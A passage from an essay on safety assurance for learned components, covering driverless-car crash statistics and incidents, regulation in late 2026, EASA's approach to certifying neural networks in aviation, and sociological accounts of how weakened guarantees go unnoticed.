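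The most fundamental objection is that the software keeps changing. Lorenzo Strigini, whose work with Littlewood set limits on what testing can show, defends the RAND calculation in a mailing-list exchange that appears in Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. He says the calculation assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Waymo updates its software, changes its vehicles and enters new cities, so its 271 million miles come from many different systems.

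Waymo points out that researchers often pool versions, and even manufacturers, when they study a technology such as automatic emergency braking. It adds that splitting the data would leave too few crashes in each part. Some evidence also suggests that pooling does not hide a decline in safety. Teoh and colleagues found a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers, compared with 64% and 55% in earlier studies, which they say suggests that Waymo has maintained its safety while its technology and operating area changed.

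A bad update takes longer to detect in crash statistics when the crashes it causes are of a rare kind. Waymo drove roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, or about 17 million a month. At its past rates, it would have about 11 injury crashes a month, so if an update doubled that rate, the increase would probably show within weeks. Serious crashes happen only about once every five or six months, so an update that doubled their number could run for years before anyone could distinguish its effect from chance.

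Waymo says it uses a safety case to judge whether software is "safe enough" before each release, and that these statistics are not meant to establish this. The crash record is a later check on whether the process worked. This division is sensible, but the public sees only the statistics in detail and has to take most of the evidence about any particular release on trust.

### Three cases that averages would miss

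On 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it changed the label, it discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

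Nothing had broken, so the crash is a clear example of a functional insufficiency. Uber relied on a human operator to catch such errors, and the operator was watching a video on a phone. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and too little protection against the boredom of watching a machine that usually works. It traced these failings to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division or safety manager, and it had recently cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

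A crash rate would not have revealed this weakness beforehand, because Uber's fleet had driven only a few million miles and human drivers average about one death per 90 million. Investigators found it by examining how the company managed risk. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing within days of the crash. The NTSB later recommended that the federal regulator require companies to submit safety assessments, which were then voluntary, and evaluate them.

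The second case concerns whether the data were reported honestly. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. A careful human driver would almost certainly have remained stopped.

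Cruise's first reports to the federal regulator left out the dragging. California's motor vehicle department said Cruise had also failed to show it that part of the video, and suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide. In 2024 it agreed to pay the federal regulator $1.5 million for the incomplete reports, and in a separate settlement with prosecutors it admitted filing a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of that year.

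Only weeks before the crash, Cruise had published its own comparison showing that its cars had fewer collisions than human ride-hailing drivers. The comparison may have been correct, but all these statistics depend on crash reports that operators write, and Cruise had left the most serious fact out of its report on its worst crash. IIHS could not check Cruise's claim with its own method because Cruise had not released enough mileage data. IIHS could only count Cruise's crashes, and it found 41 in driverless operation that a reasonable person might have reported.

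The third case involved no crash, so crash statistics would not include it. US drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In 2025, Waymo cars in Atlanta and Austin drove past stopped school buses. The Austin school district had recorded about 20 incidents by early December, some after a software update meant to fix the problem. The federal regulator opened an investigation, and Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December to change their software. The NTSB began its own investigation in January 2026.

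No child was hurt in these incidents, so the table above does not count them. When Waymo announced the recall, its chief safety officer cited the company's low rate of pedestrian injuries. That figure was accurate, but it did not measure the risk of illegally passing school buses. Every car in the fleet runs the same software, so any of them can repeat this error in the same known situation, whereas a human driver who passes a bus illegally is only one driver among many.

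Crash data also do not record the delay when a driverless car blocks an ambulance. In July 2026, US officials told developers to stop their vehicles from obstructing emergency services. They called a vehicle that cannot deal safely with first responders "a danger to the general public", according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*.

### What regulators ask for in late 2026

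Governments have drawn on these cases more than on the averages. The main international rules come from a United Nations forum on vehicle standards, which approved two texts on automated driving on 24 June 2026. One is a global technical regulation, which countries such as the United States and China can write into their own law. The other, which is not yet in force, is a regulation for countries that approve vehicle types before sale and recognise each other's approvals. Under a United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July, it will be adopted unless more than a fifth of the member countries object by the end of January 2027.

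The rules' central requirement is that an automated driving system be free of unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*). The rules do not define this standard numerically. A co-chair of the drafting group explains that they rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on fixed tests with pass marks (session records in GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The maker must operate an audited safety management system, which Uber lacked in 2018. It must also submit a safety case, record driving data, and report on performance once the cars are on the road (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026).

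A competent and careful driver is a stricter standard than the average driver in Waymo's statistics, but a vaguer one, because nobody has measured how often such a driver crashes. The proposed guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats this driver as a general concept and leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply it. They may model a reference driver or define the right behaviour in particular situations, and the guidance does not favour either approach. Like ISO/PAS 8800, the rules leave much of the decision about how much evidence is enough to the individual safety case.

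Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses nearly the same words. It requires the government to write a statement of safety principles, which must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The principles must also aim to make British roads safer overall than they would be without the vehicles. Statistics could test the second aim directly, but testing the first requires a judgement about what a careful driver would have done.

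Before a vehicle may drive itself on British roads, the government must be satisfied that it can do so safely and legally, and a company must accept responsibility for how it drives. The Act leaves the form of the evidence to later regulations, but it requires the government to monitor how authorised vehicles perform and publish reports. It also makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information or give false information. The Cruise case shows why such an offence is useful. In 2025, the government planned to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027.

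The US federal government requires the least before a car goes on the road. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles to federal standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and airbags but do not test driving ability. Some states, including California, require permits. The main federal duty specific to automated driving is to report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), under an order first issued in 2021. NHTSA raised the threshold for reporting minor damage in June 2025 and sought in 2026 to renew the scheme for three years with lighter requirements.

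This may change, because the US supported the UN's global regulation, which requires a safety case. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each signatory is then expected to begin incorporating the regulation into national law or to give written notice that it cannot. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the administration is also developing requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. NHTSA plans to identify the driving skills that matter and assess them with objective, repeatable tests. The government also wants wider use, and Garner-Bunch's *USDOT maps the road ahead for autonomous trucks* (2026) describes a national strategy for moving from limited to broader deployments.

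| | United Nations rules | Britain | US federal government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Safety case before use | Required | Form of evidence left to regulations | Not required |
| Crash statistics before use | No fixed threshold | No fixed threshold in the Act | Not required |
| Reporting after use begins | Required | Required, with criminal penalties for false information | Required for crashes |

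None of the three requires the kind of guarantee that RSS was meant to give. The US relies most heavily on evidence collected after deployment, yet as of July 2026 it had no national requirement for companies to report mileage. Only Waymo publishes enough mileage data for outsiders to calculate a crash rate. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, warned that the present system isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion. Teoh and colleagues had to read hundreds of crash descriptions by hand, and their results, published in July 2026, only run through the end of 2024. Waymo has driven about four fifths of its miles since then.

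## Aviation certification and the European regulator's approach to machine learning

Aviation has had a numerical safety threshold for decades, whereas regulators let driverless taxis onto the road without one. On large aircraft, any failure that would probably destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which regulators take to mean a probability of less than about one in a billion (10^-9) per flight hour. At that rate, if a thousand aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, the expected number of such failures from any one cause is 0.09.

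Regulators based the limit for each type of catastrophic failure, one per billion flight hours, on a rough calculation. Large aircraft used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one accident from system failures per ten million hours. They then assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about a hundred ways to fail catastrophically, and divided the allowance by a hundred.

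### How software meets the 10^-9 rule

Engineers can calculate how often hardware will fail from the failure rates of its parts. Software has no such rates, and Butler and Finelli showed that no feasible test can measure a failure rate as low as aviation requires. Regulators instead accept evidence of how carefully developers wrote and checked the software, usually under the 2011 standard DO-178C. The software's assurance level depends on the worst effect a failure could have.

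| Worst effect of a failure | Limit per flight hour | Software level | Failure-free hours needed to show it by testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 10^-9 | A | 3 billion |
| Hazardous | 10^-7 | B | 30 million |
| Major | 10^-5 | C | 300,000 |
| Minor | 10^-3 | D | 3,000 |

The last column applies the rule of three and is not part of the standard. Level A software has no calculated failure rate, but regulators accept it in functions where the limit is 10^-9.

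Developers working to DO-178C break each requirement into more detailed ones until a programmer can turn them directly into code. They trace every piece of code back to a requirement and every requirement forward to code and tests. They then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests exercise. Code that no test reaches may do something no requirement covers, so the developers must explain it or remove it.

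Level A has the strictest coverage rule, which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. If a warning must sound when the landing gear is up and the aircraft is below 500 feet, three tests are enough: gear up below 500 feet, gear down below 500 feet, and gear up above 500 feet.

The process checks that software meets its requirements, but not that the requirements are safe. The flight control software involved in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, behaved as specified, but its design relied on a single sensor to measure the angle of the oncoming air. The older guarantee was therefore a demanding target supported by a record of careful work, which did not prove that the target had been met.

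### Why tracing and coverage fail for a trained network

Developers can still write a requirement such as "find the runway from five kilometres away" and test a network against it, but they cannot break it down into requirements for individual weights. As with a trained detector in a car, they can trace a weight back only to the data and the training program.

Structural coverage becomes too easy to achieve. The code of a simple network is a short loop that multiplies, adds and replaces negative sums with zero. One test image runs every line and almost certainly produces both positive and negative sums, so it can meet even the Level A rule. The tester then has full coverage but knows almost nothing about how the network handles other images.

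*Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) attributes the conflict partly to AI being adaptive and non-deterministic. Those terms describe components that keep learning in flight. A network with fixed weights gives the same output for the same input, apart from rounding, so the larger problem is that nobody specified what each part should do.

### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began working on how to certify machine learning in July 2019 with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight software based on neural networks. EASA published their first joint report in 2020. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes this first project and a second one that ended in May 2021. The first project used a system that guides a landing aircraft by camera, and the second used a system that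 spots other aircraft.

The first project proposed "learning assurance", which moves much of the scrutiny from code to data and training. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements on the way down and matching tests on the way up. EASA and Daedalean turned it into a W by adding a second descent and ascent in the middle.

1. Engineers set requirements for the learned component and for its data.
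2. They collect and label separate data sets for training, for choosing between candidate networks, and for the final test.
3. They choose a training method, train the network and evaluate it on the test set.
4. They convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer and check that the conversion has preserved its performance.
5. They independently check that they used the data properly, then test the whole system against its requirements.

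The fourth step addresses the gap that Jia and Rinard exploited, where a proof covers one version of a network and the user runs another. Engineers who retrain the network after seeing poor test results may also need new test data, because they have used the old set to improve the design.

EASA turned these ideas into a concept paper and published its second issue in March 2024. The paper covers Level 1 AI, which assists a person who makes the decisions, and Level 2 AI, which can act by itself while a person oversees it and can override it. These levels describe how work is divided between person and machine, and are separate from the software levels A to D. Some of the paper's main objectives show what EASA wants in place of tracing and coverage.

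| Objective | EASA's wording | Nearest equivalent in DO-178C |
|---|---|---|
| DM-08 | "confirm the appropriateness of the defined ODD and of the data sets" | None |
| LM-04 | "The applicant should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds" | None |
| LM-10 | "perform requirements-based verification of the trained model behaviour" | Tests based on requirements |
| LM-13 | "verification of the robustness of the trained model in adverse conditions" | Tests with abnormal inputs |
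| LM-14 | "verify the anticipated generalisation bounds using the test data set" | None |
| LM-16 | "confirm that the trained model verification activities are complete" | Coverage analysis |

Coverage under LM-16 refers to operating conditions instead of code. EASA expects the tests to include every pair of parameters in the operational design domain (ODD), such as fog together with low sun. With ten parameters of four values each, there are 720 pairs of values, and a few dozen well-chosen tests can include them all. The parameters have more than a million full combinations, so the tests can easily miss a failure that requires three conditions at once.

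### A generalisation bound with numbers

LM-04 is the objective closest to a mathematical guarantee. The generalisation gap is the difference between a network's error rate on its training data and its true error rate in operation. A generalisation bound is a probabilistic guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random choice of data, the gap is smaller than some ε. EASA gives this formula as an example:

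ε = √[(d ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N].

N is the number of training examples. The VC dimension d measures how flexible a type of network is. It is the largest number of examples for which that type of network could fit every possible set of yes-or-no labels.

Suppose d is 13,000, about the number of parameters in an ACAS Xu network, which is probably too low an estimate. With a million training examples and δ = 0.001, the formula gives

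ε = √[(13,000 × 5.04 + 6.9) / 1,000,000] ≈ 0.26.

A network that made no mistakes in training could therefore be wrong on 26% of new inputs without violating the bound. Reducing the gap to 1% would take about 1.6 billion examples, and reducing it to 10^-9 would take about 6 × 10^23. EASA acknowledges that bounds for large networks are "often too large without an unreasonable amount of training data".

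Its interim suggestion is to calculate the bound from a large separate test set, so that the bound doesn't depend on the network's flexibility. If the network makes no errors on a million independent test images, its error rate is below about 7 in a million with 99.9% confidence. But the aviation limit is per hour, and a camera that takes one image a second supplies 3,600 images an hour. The bound therefore allows about 0.025 errors per hour, 25 million times the limit for a catastrophic failure. This comparison is somewhat harsh, since tracking software can discard an isolated error, but the software helps less when a network misreads the same runway in successive images.

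Both bounds assume that images in service come from the same distribution as those in the data set. EASA's objectives therefore include checks that the data are complete and representative, though EASA concedes that judging completeness usually takes extensive expert work. Cima and colleagues call it an "essential prerequisite" to check during operation that inputs still fit the distribution. LM-04 sets no maximum for the bound, so an applicant could provide a very loose one, and the safety assessment has to determine whether it is good enough.

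### An exact guarantee when the right answers are known

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, do without the statistics for collision avoidance. They trained networks to reproduce the advisories in two simplified lookup tables, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. They then checked the networks at every point in the tables and stored the correct answer wherever a network was wrong. In operation, the program checks the stored answers first and uses the network only if none applies. A learned Bloom filter's backup works the same way, because in both cases the builder can list every mistake in advance.

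The networks for turns were right at 99.65% of the points and took up under 5 megabytes, including corrections. Those for climbs and descents were right at 97.77% and took up about 223 megabytes, nearly all of it for corrections. Less accurate networks would have been just as safe but needed more memory. Christensen and colleagues argue that this method satisfies LM-04 with a generalisation gap of exactly zero.

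The guarantee is worst-case, but it covers only the points in the table. A real encounter usually falls between them, and the program rounds it to the nearest point. An earlier version of the method, by Damour and colleagues, proved agreement over continuous regions. The simplified table for turns also fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second. A full-scale table would have over a billion points per network instead of about 54,000. The method can't work for a camera, because nobody has a table of correct answers for all possible images.

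### Run-time assurance

Another way to keep a worst-case guarantee is to stop relying on the learned component for safety. In run-time assurance, the learned component normally controls the aircraft while a simple monitor checks whether the aircraft is nearing an unsafe state. If so, the monitor hands control to a simple backup. Engineers develop the monitor and the backup by conventional methods, so only they need the highest level of assurance.

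Suppose a learned controller flies a drone towards a boundary at 20 metres per second. The monitor needs half a second to switch to the backup controller, during which the learned controller might accelerate the drone at up to 5 m/s². The backup then brakes at 5 m/s². The drone travels 10.6 metres during the switch and another 50.6 while braking, so the monitor must act when the boundary is still at least 61.3 metres away. The drone then stops in time regardless of what the learned controller commanded. The proof works like the one for following distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, and assumes that the position and speed measurements are correct and that the backup can still brake at 5 m/s² in a tailwind.

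This arrangement depends on a backup that can reach safety from wherever the monitor switches to it. A drone can stop and hover, but an aircraft about to touch down can climb away only until a certain point. The switch must also happen at the right time. The X-15's pilot could have disengaged the adaptive controller but had no indication that he needed to.

The monitor must also measure the danger without relying on the learned component. Satellite navigation and an altimeter can show whether a drone is near a boundary. But if a neural network estimates the runway's position from a camera image, a monitor that uses that estimate will repeat the network's mistakes. The monitor could check the estimate against satellite navigation, but where satellite navigation is accurate enough to catch every dangerous error, the aircraft needs the camera less.

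In *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2023) study an unmanned aircraft that taxis using a neural network as a sensor. They fit a Gaussian process to estimate how far the network can be trusted, and propose switching to another configuration when confidence is too low. This may well make taxiing safer, but the decision to switch rests on a statistical estimate.

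Without a proof that the monitor works, engineers face the original testing problem again. Suppose a network fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, and the whole system must fail no more than once in a billion hours. The monitor may then miss at most one failure in 100,000. To show this by testing, engineers would need to see it catch about 300,000 failures in a row, which would take about 3 billion hours at the network's failure rate. They could create failures artificially, but would have to argue that these resemble real ones.

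### From guidance to regulation

EASA's concept papers are guidance, and its *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* sets out the plan for turning them into rules. The plan builds on the second issue of the concept paper and responds to the EU's AI Act, under which aviation rules must take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk AI. EASA intends to write general rules for trustworthy AI first, and then adapt more than a dozen aviation regulations, from aircraft design to air traffic control.

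EASA proposed the general rules first, in Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 on 10 November 2025. They cover Level 1 and Level 2 systems that learn from data, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. EASA left reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and generative AI for later. It planned a second proposal, in 2026, to apply the framework to each area of aviation. EASA expects the first proposal "to maintain the current level of safety".

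In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released a draft third issue of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems, which may operate with no person present. Christensen and colleagues report that it splits LM-04 into one objective for a bound set in advance and another for checking generalisation afterwards. They expect that large networks will still be unable to meet the first objective because statistical theory will remain too weak.

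The United States has published less detail. The 2024 roadmap of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separates "learned" AI, which developers train before use, from "learning" AI, which changes in operation. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* explains that the second kind needs extra monitoring in flight. EASA is stricter and for now accepts no system that learns in operation. The FAA had also worked with Daedalean to test whether the W-shaped process could satisfy the intent of US certification. AVweb reports that the results were meant to inform policy on optional equipment that may improve safety.

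A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE is writing an industry standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It could eventually do for learned components what DO-178C does for conventional software. Gabreau and colleagues have used the committee's framework to build an assurance case for a collision-avoidance system that combines networks with a table. In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues, who call the standard AS6983, still described it as forthcoming.

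### Openness and the limit on critical uses

The 10^-9 rule remains intact mainly because EASA has kept learned components away from the functions the rule governs. EASA's 2024 concept paper initially excludes components trained on labelled examples from software levels A and B, and limits components trained without labels to level D. It also bars applicants from reducing the assurance level of items within a learned component, a reduction that redundancy can justify in conventional designs. Christensen and colleagues' survey of the field found conventional certification methods workable for learned components only up to level C.

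This cut-off is close to the point where testing stops being practical. A level C function needs the equivalent of 300,000 failure-free hours, which a large programme of simulation and flight tests might supply, but level B needs 30 million. EASA attributes the limit to a lack of operating experience and accepted methods, and says it will revisit the limit as experience grows.

EASA's openness made the limit easier to justify but did not strengthen the evidence. It published the formula, admitted that the results were too weak for large networks, and warned that current technology might not meet some of its objectives, all while working with a company that wanted to sell such systems. EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific regulators that AI "cannot lower safety expectations", but this was a description of the target, and nobody yet has evidence that learned perception meets the strictest one.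 AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) quotes a more modest aim, "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas".

The restriction can also exclude AI applications that, according to EASA, reduce existing risks in ways that conventional methods can't. A low-risk rating can depend on a pilot noticing the system's mistakes, and EASA lists excessive trust in AI among its concerns. With Level 3 systems there may be no pilot to notice them, so designers will need either a monitor that doesn't rely on learned perception or much stronger evidence about the network.

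## Who noticed the weaker guarantees and how

Before anyone used learned components in a critical aircraft function, EASA set out what they could not yet guarantee. In other fields, people found out later, sometimes through an accident. The table compares the cases, and its last column measures time from the publication or first use of the new approach unless otherwise noted.

| Case | Guarantee before | Guarantee after | What weakened | Who noticed, and how | Years |
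|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-15 flight control | Stability margin calculated for fixed gains | A rule that searched for the best gain, with a good flight record | Assumptions became uncheckable | NASA engineers, after a fatal accident | 6 |
| Adaptive control theory | Fixed gains with a margin for unmodelled dynamics | Stability for every command, if the plant has the assumed structure | Proof covers a model | Rohrs and colleagues, with a counterexample | 2 |
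| Learned Bloom filters | Error rate holds for every outside item | Error rate holds for items like those tested | "Every" became "most" | Kraska and colleagues, at publication; Mitzenmacher, by analysis | Under 1 |
| SafeOpt | All trials safe with a stated probability | Few reported accidents with a hand-picked constant | Proof covers a program nobody ran | Fiedler and colleagues, by running it again on known functions | 9 |
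| Neural network verification | Engineers could look up every entry in a table | Proofs for selected inputs, in exact arithmetic | Property got narrower; proof covers a model | Katz and colleagues, at publication; Jia and Rinard, with an attack | 3 |
| Car software | Each unit traced to a written requirement | Test scores and an assurance argument | Assumptions became uncheckable | Spanfelner and colleagues, by analysis; an ISO committee, in a new document | 1 and 13, from the 2011 standard |
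| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | Statistical tests of the whole car | Proof about planning, if perception is right | Proof covers a part | Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, at publication; Koopman, by criticising the independence assumption | Under 1 |
| Driverless taxis | Engineers' numerical targets, never a proof | Fewer crashes per mile than average drivers | "Every" became "most" | Kalra and Paddock, by calculation; investigators, after accidents | Before launch, then case by case |
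| Aviation software | All code traced and tested | Checks on data and a bound on average error | "Every" became "most" | EASA and Daedalean, in a joint study | Before approval |

In most of these cases, someone openly stated the change at the start. Even the SafeOpt experimenters published the constants they used. People took longer to work out the consequences of the change. The SafeOpt test took nine years to appear, though it needed only a computer and some artificial functions. At the average failure rate Fiedler and colleagues found, about four in a hundred runs would have included an unsafe trial.

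The people who noticed the weaker guarantees often knew the older ones well. Mitzenmacher was an expert on ordinary Bloom filters, Koopman was a safety engineer, and Rohrs and colleagues compared adaptive controllers with the margins that designers of fixed-gain controllers relied on. The table includes only cases that somebody noticed, so it can't show how often weakened guarantees go unnoticed.

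### The VIPER microprocessor and the certainty trough

One explanation for the delay is that as results pass from their authors to sellers and users, people keep a word such as "proved" but drop the conditions attached to it. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied this problem in *Mechanizing Proof* (2001), a history of computer-checked proof. One of his main cases, the VIPER microprocessor, had no learned components.

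A British defence laboratory, the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, designed the VIPER chip in the 1980s for systems whose failure could kill people. MacKenzie recounts in *Knowing Machines* that the designers described the chip at four levels, from the instructions a programmer uses down to individual logic gates, and planned to prove that each level correctly implemented the one above. In a paper they finished at the end of 1986, they wrote that they had proved mathematically that the gates matched the top-level specification, but also made clear that part of the proof was unfinished. By 1988, an advertisement for seminars on VIPER promised "a proof that the chip conforms to" its specification, and the technical press was reporting that the design had no faults.

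NASA commissioned a review from Computational Logic, a Texas company. Brock and Hunt went through the chain of proofs in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (1991).

| Link | Evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Top level to second level | A proof by hand, then a computer-checked proof of over a million steps | The computer-checked proof exposed errors in the second-level description, which invalidated the hand proof |
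| Top level directly to third level | An unfinished computer-checked proof | Nobody proved that the results matched, including for addition and subtraction |
| Third level to gates | More than 6,000 test patterns | Nobody proved that the patterns covered every case, and they tested the arithmetic unit only in 4-bit slices |

The only finished proof ended at the second level, which the later work bypassed, so the argument for the actual chip did not rely on it. The top-level specification also left out some of VIPER's safety features, such as halting when the memory fails to respond. Brock and Hunt concluded that claims of formal verification were "unfounded", though they admired the project and accepted that its engineers had checked the design extensively by conventional means.

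Avra Cohn, who wrote VIPER's computer-checked proofs at Cambridge University, was already worried about how the chip was marketed. She pointed out that no proof can show that a specification matches what its designers intended, or that a physical chip matches its diagram. The project's leader, John Kershaw, agreed in a foreword to the NASA report that, strictly speaking, nobody can claim a "proof" of a physical device. Charter Technologies, which had licensed VIPER technology, sued the Ministry of Defence in 1991, alleging that the claim of proof was a misrepresentation, although nobody had found a fault in the chips. The company went into liquidation before the case reached court.

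Martyn Thomas, who ran a software company, defended the claim by arguing that most proofs in mathematics are informal too. The Ministry of Defence's 1991 software standard distinguished "formal proof" from "rigorous argument" and preferred formal proof. But even a rigorous argument would have needed to show that the test patterns covered every case, so Thomas's defence doesn't fill the gaps that Brock and Hunt found.

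In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) argues that uncertainty about a technology is often lowest at a middle distance from it, among people who use or promote a result without having produced it. Those who produced the result know its weak points, and those alienated from the technology distrust it. The blog post *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007) objects that this scale mixes two things, because the strongest doubts about accuracy in MacKenzie's study of nuclear missiles came partly from supporters of rival bomber aircraft, who had political reasons for them.

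Neural network verification fits MacKenzie's pattern. Katz and colleagues warned that rounding errors could make Reluplex unsound, but later that year *DeepSafe* called it "sound" without repeating the warning. But authors also drop their own conditions. The abstract of Cohen and colleagues' smoothing paper left out the 0.1% error allowance, and Mobileye called its own model of driving "comprehensive". SafeOpt fits the pattern least well, because Andreas Krause co-wrote both the original theorem and the drone experiments that used a constant instead. In *Proof and the computer* (1996), MacKenzie warned that commercial and regulatory settings tempt people to claim certainty. That temptation can affect authors as well as users.

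### Gradual acceptance of warning signs

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the January 1986 space shuttle accident, which killed seven people. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and under the original design hot gas was not supposed to damage them at all. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded a ring, analysed the damage and judged it acceptable. When later flights showed more erosion, they compared it with damage they had already accepted rather than with the original design. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance", and emphasised that those involved were mostly following their organisation's rules.

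Before the Challenger accident, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. By the rule of three, that record could not rule out a loss rate as high as about 12% per flight, even if conditions stayed the same. The accident flight took off in much colder weather than any before it, and cold stiffens the O-rings.

The X-15's adaptive controller is the closest parallel in the table to Vaughan's pattern. It regularly departed from its intended behaviour, usually without harm, and NASA kept flying it. However, the flight reports do not show whether engineers gradually changed their idea of acceptable behaviour, as the shuttle engineers did.

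Gradual acceptance explains the SafeOpt case less well. Each successful experiment made the constant look more normal, but the experimenters had no warning sign, such as a burnt seal, to explain away. They relied on a convention that nobody had tested. Gradual acceptance does not explain the changes in car and aviation standards at all, because committees and regulators wrote those changes down and asked for comments.

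### Regulators who depend on manufacturers

Downer (2009) argues in *Watching the Watchmaker* that regulators often cannot judge complex technology directly and have to judge the people who build it instead. His main example is the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Regulators may therefore not notice a weakened guarantee before an accident happens.

Even a simple-looking test requires disputed judgements. To check whether an engine can survive hitting a bird, testers fire birds into it from a cannon. The rules call for the worst realistic impact, so someone must decide which part of the engine is most vulnerable and how fast the bird should travel. The FAA chose 200 knots, arguing that faster impacts would put less stress on the fan blades. A pilots' association doubted this and pointed out that aircraft often fly faster than 200 knots at low altitude.

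The FAA authorises engineers employed by manufacturers to do much of the checking on its behalf. In its two main branches, these engineers outnumbered FAA certification staff by about 3 to 1 in 1980 and 11 to 1 in 1992. An internal review in 1989 found that the FAA had delegated practically all the certification work on the Boeing 747-400's flight management system because its staff did not know the system well enough. Downer argues that more money would not solve this, because judging a design takes experience that comes from working on it.

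This dependence did not make aircraft obviously unsafe. Of 120 major accidents with a known cause between 1982 and 1991, only 12.5% resulted from a failure of the aircraft's design or systems. In a separate paper, Downer argues that calculations of a new airframe's reliability cannot work in principle but do work in practice, for reasons specific to aviation. He warns against assuming that similar calculations will work for nuclear power.

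Dependence on industry is a clearer problem with driverless cars, because regulators rely on operators to report crashes, and Cruise's first reports were incomplete. Without outside data, this dependence limits what a regulator can find out. It does not always make the regulator lenient, though. EASA worked with a company that wanted to sell learned systems and still published how weak the available guarantees were. Dependence on industry also can't explain the cases from control theory, Bloom filters, SafeOpt and network verification, because no regulator was involved in them.

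### The case for probabilistic guarantees

Chen, Aravena and Zhou (2007), in *Risk Analysis in Robust Control*, argue that a weaker guarantee can be an improvement, because the "worst case" in a worst-case guarantee is a guess. To get such a guarantee, an engineer chooses a range for each uncertain quantity and proves that the controller works throughout those ranges. Chen and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of linear systems, any controller designed this way becomes unstable for some values outside the ranges, so the risk depends on how often those values occur.

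As an example, Chen and colleagues compare two controllers for the plant q/(s − p), where q and p are uncertain and normally distributed. The mean of q is 20, with a standard deviation of 5, and the mean of p is −10, with a standard deviation of 10. The engineer assumes that each lies within 17 of its mean, so q is between 3 and 37 and p is between −27 and 7.

| | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
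| Formula | 30/(s + 10) | 2 |
| Stable when | p < 10 and p < 3q | p < 2q |
| Share of the assumed range where it works | 100% | 99.98% |
| Actual probability of instability | 2.3% | 0.02% |

Only controller A has a worst-case guarantee, but it is 112 times as likely to be unstable as controller B. It fails whenever p reaches 10, which is just outside the assumed range and only two standard deviations above average. Within the assumed range, controller B fails only when q is near its minimum and p is near its maximum, which is very unlikely. In a second example, the controller with the guarantee is about 22,000 times as likely to fail as the one without it.

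These examples prove that a worst-case guarantee can favour the more dangerous design, but they do not prove that this happens often. The comparison depends on the range the engineer chooses. If the engineer had allowed for deviations of 16 instead of 17, both controllers would have had the guarantee. Chen and colleagues also assume that the probabilities are known. If both standard deviations were twice as large, controller A would be only four to five times as likely to fail as B. A companion paper, *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis* (2007), acknowledges that designers generally do not know how much of the probability a given range covers. Cheng and colleagues found a similar weakness in Gaussian models of driving.

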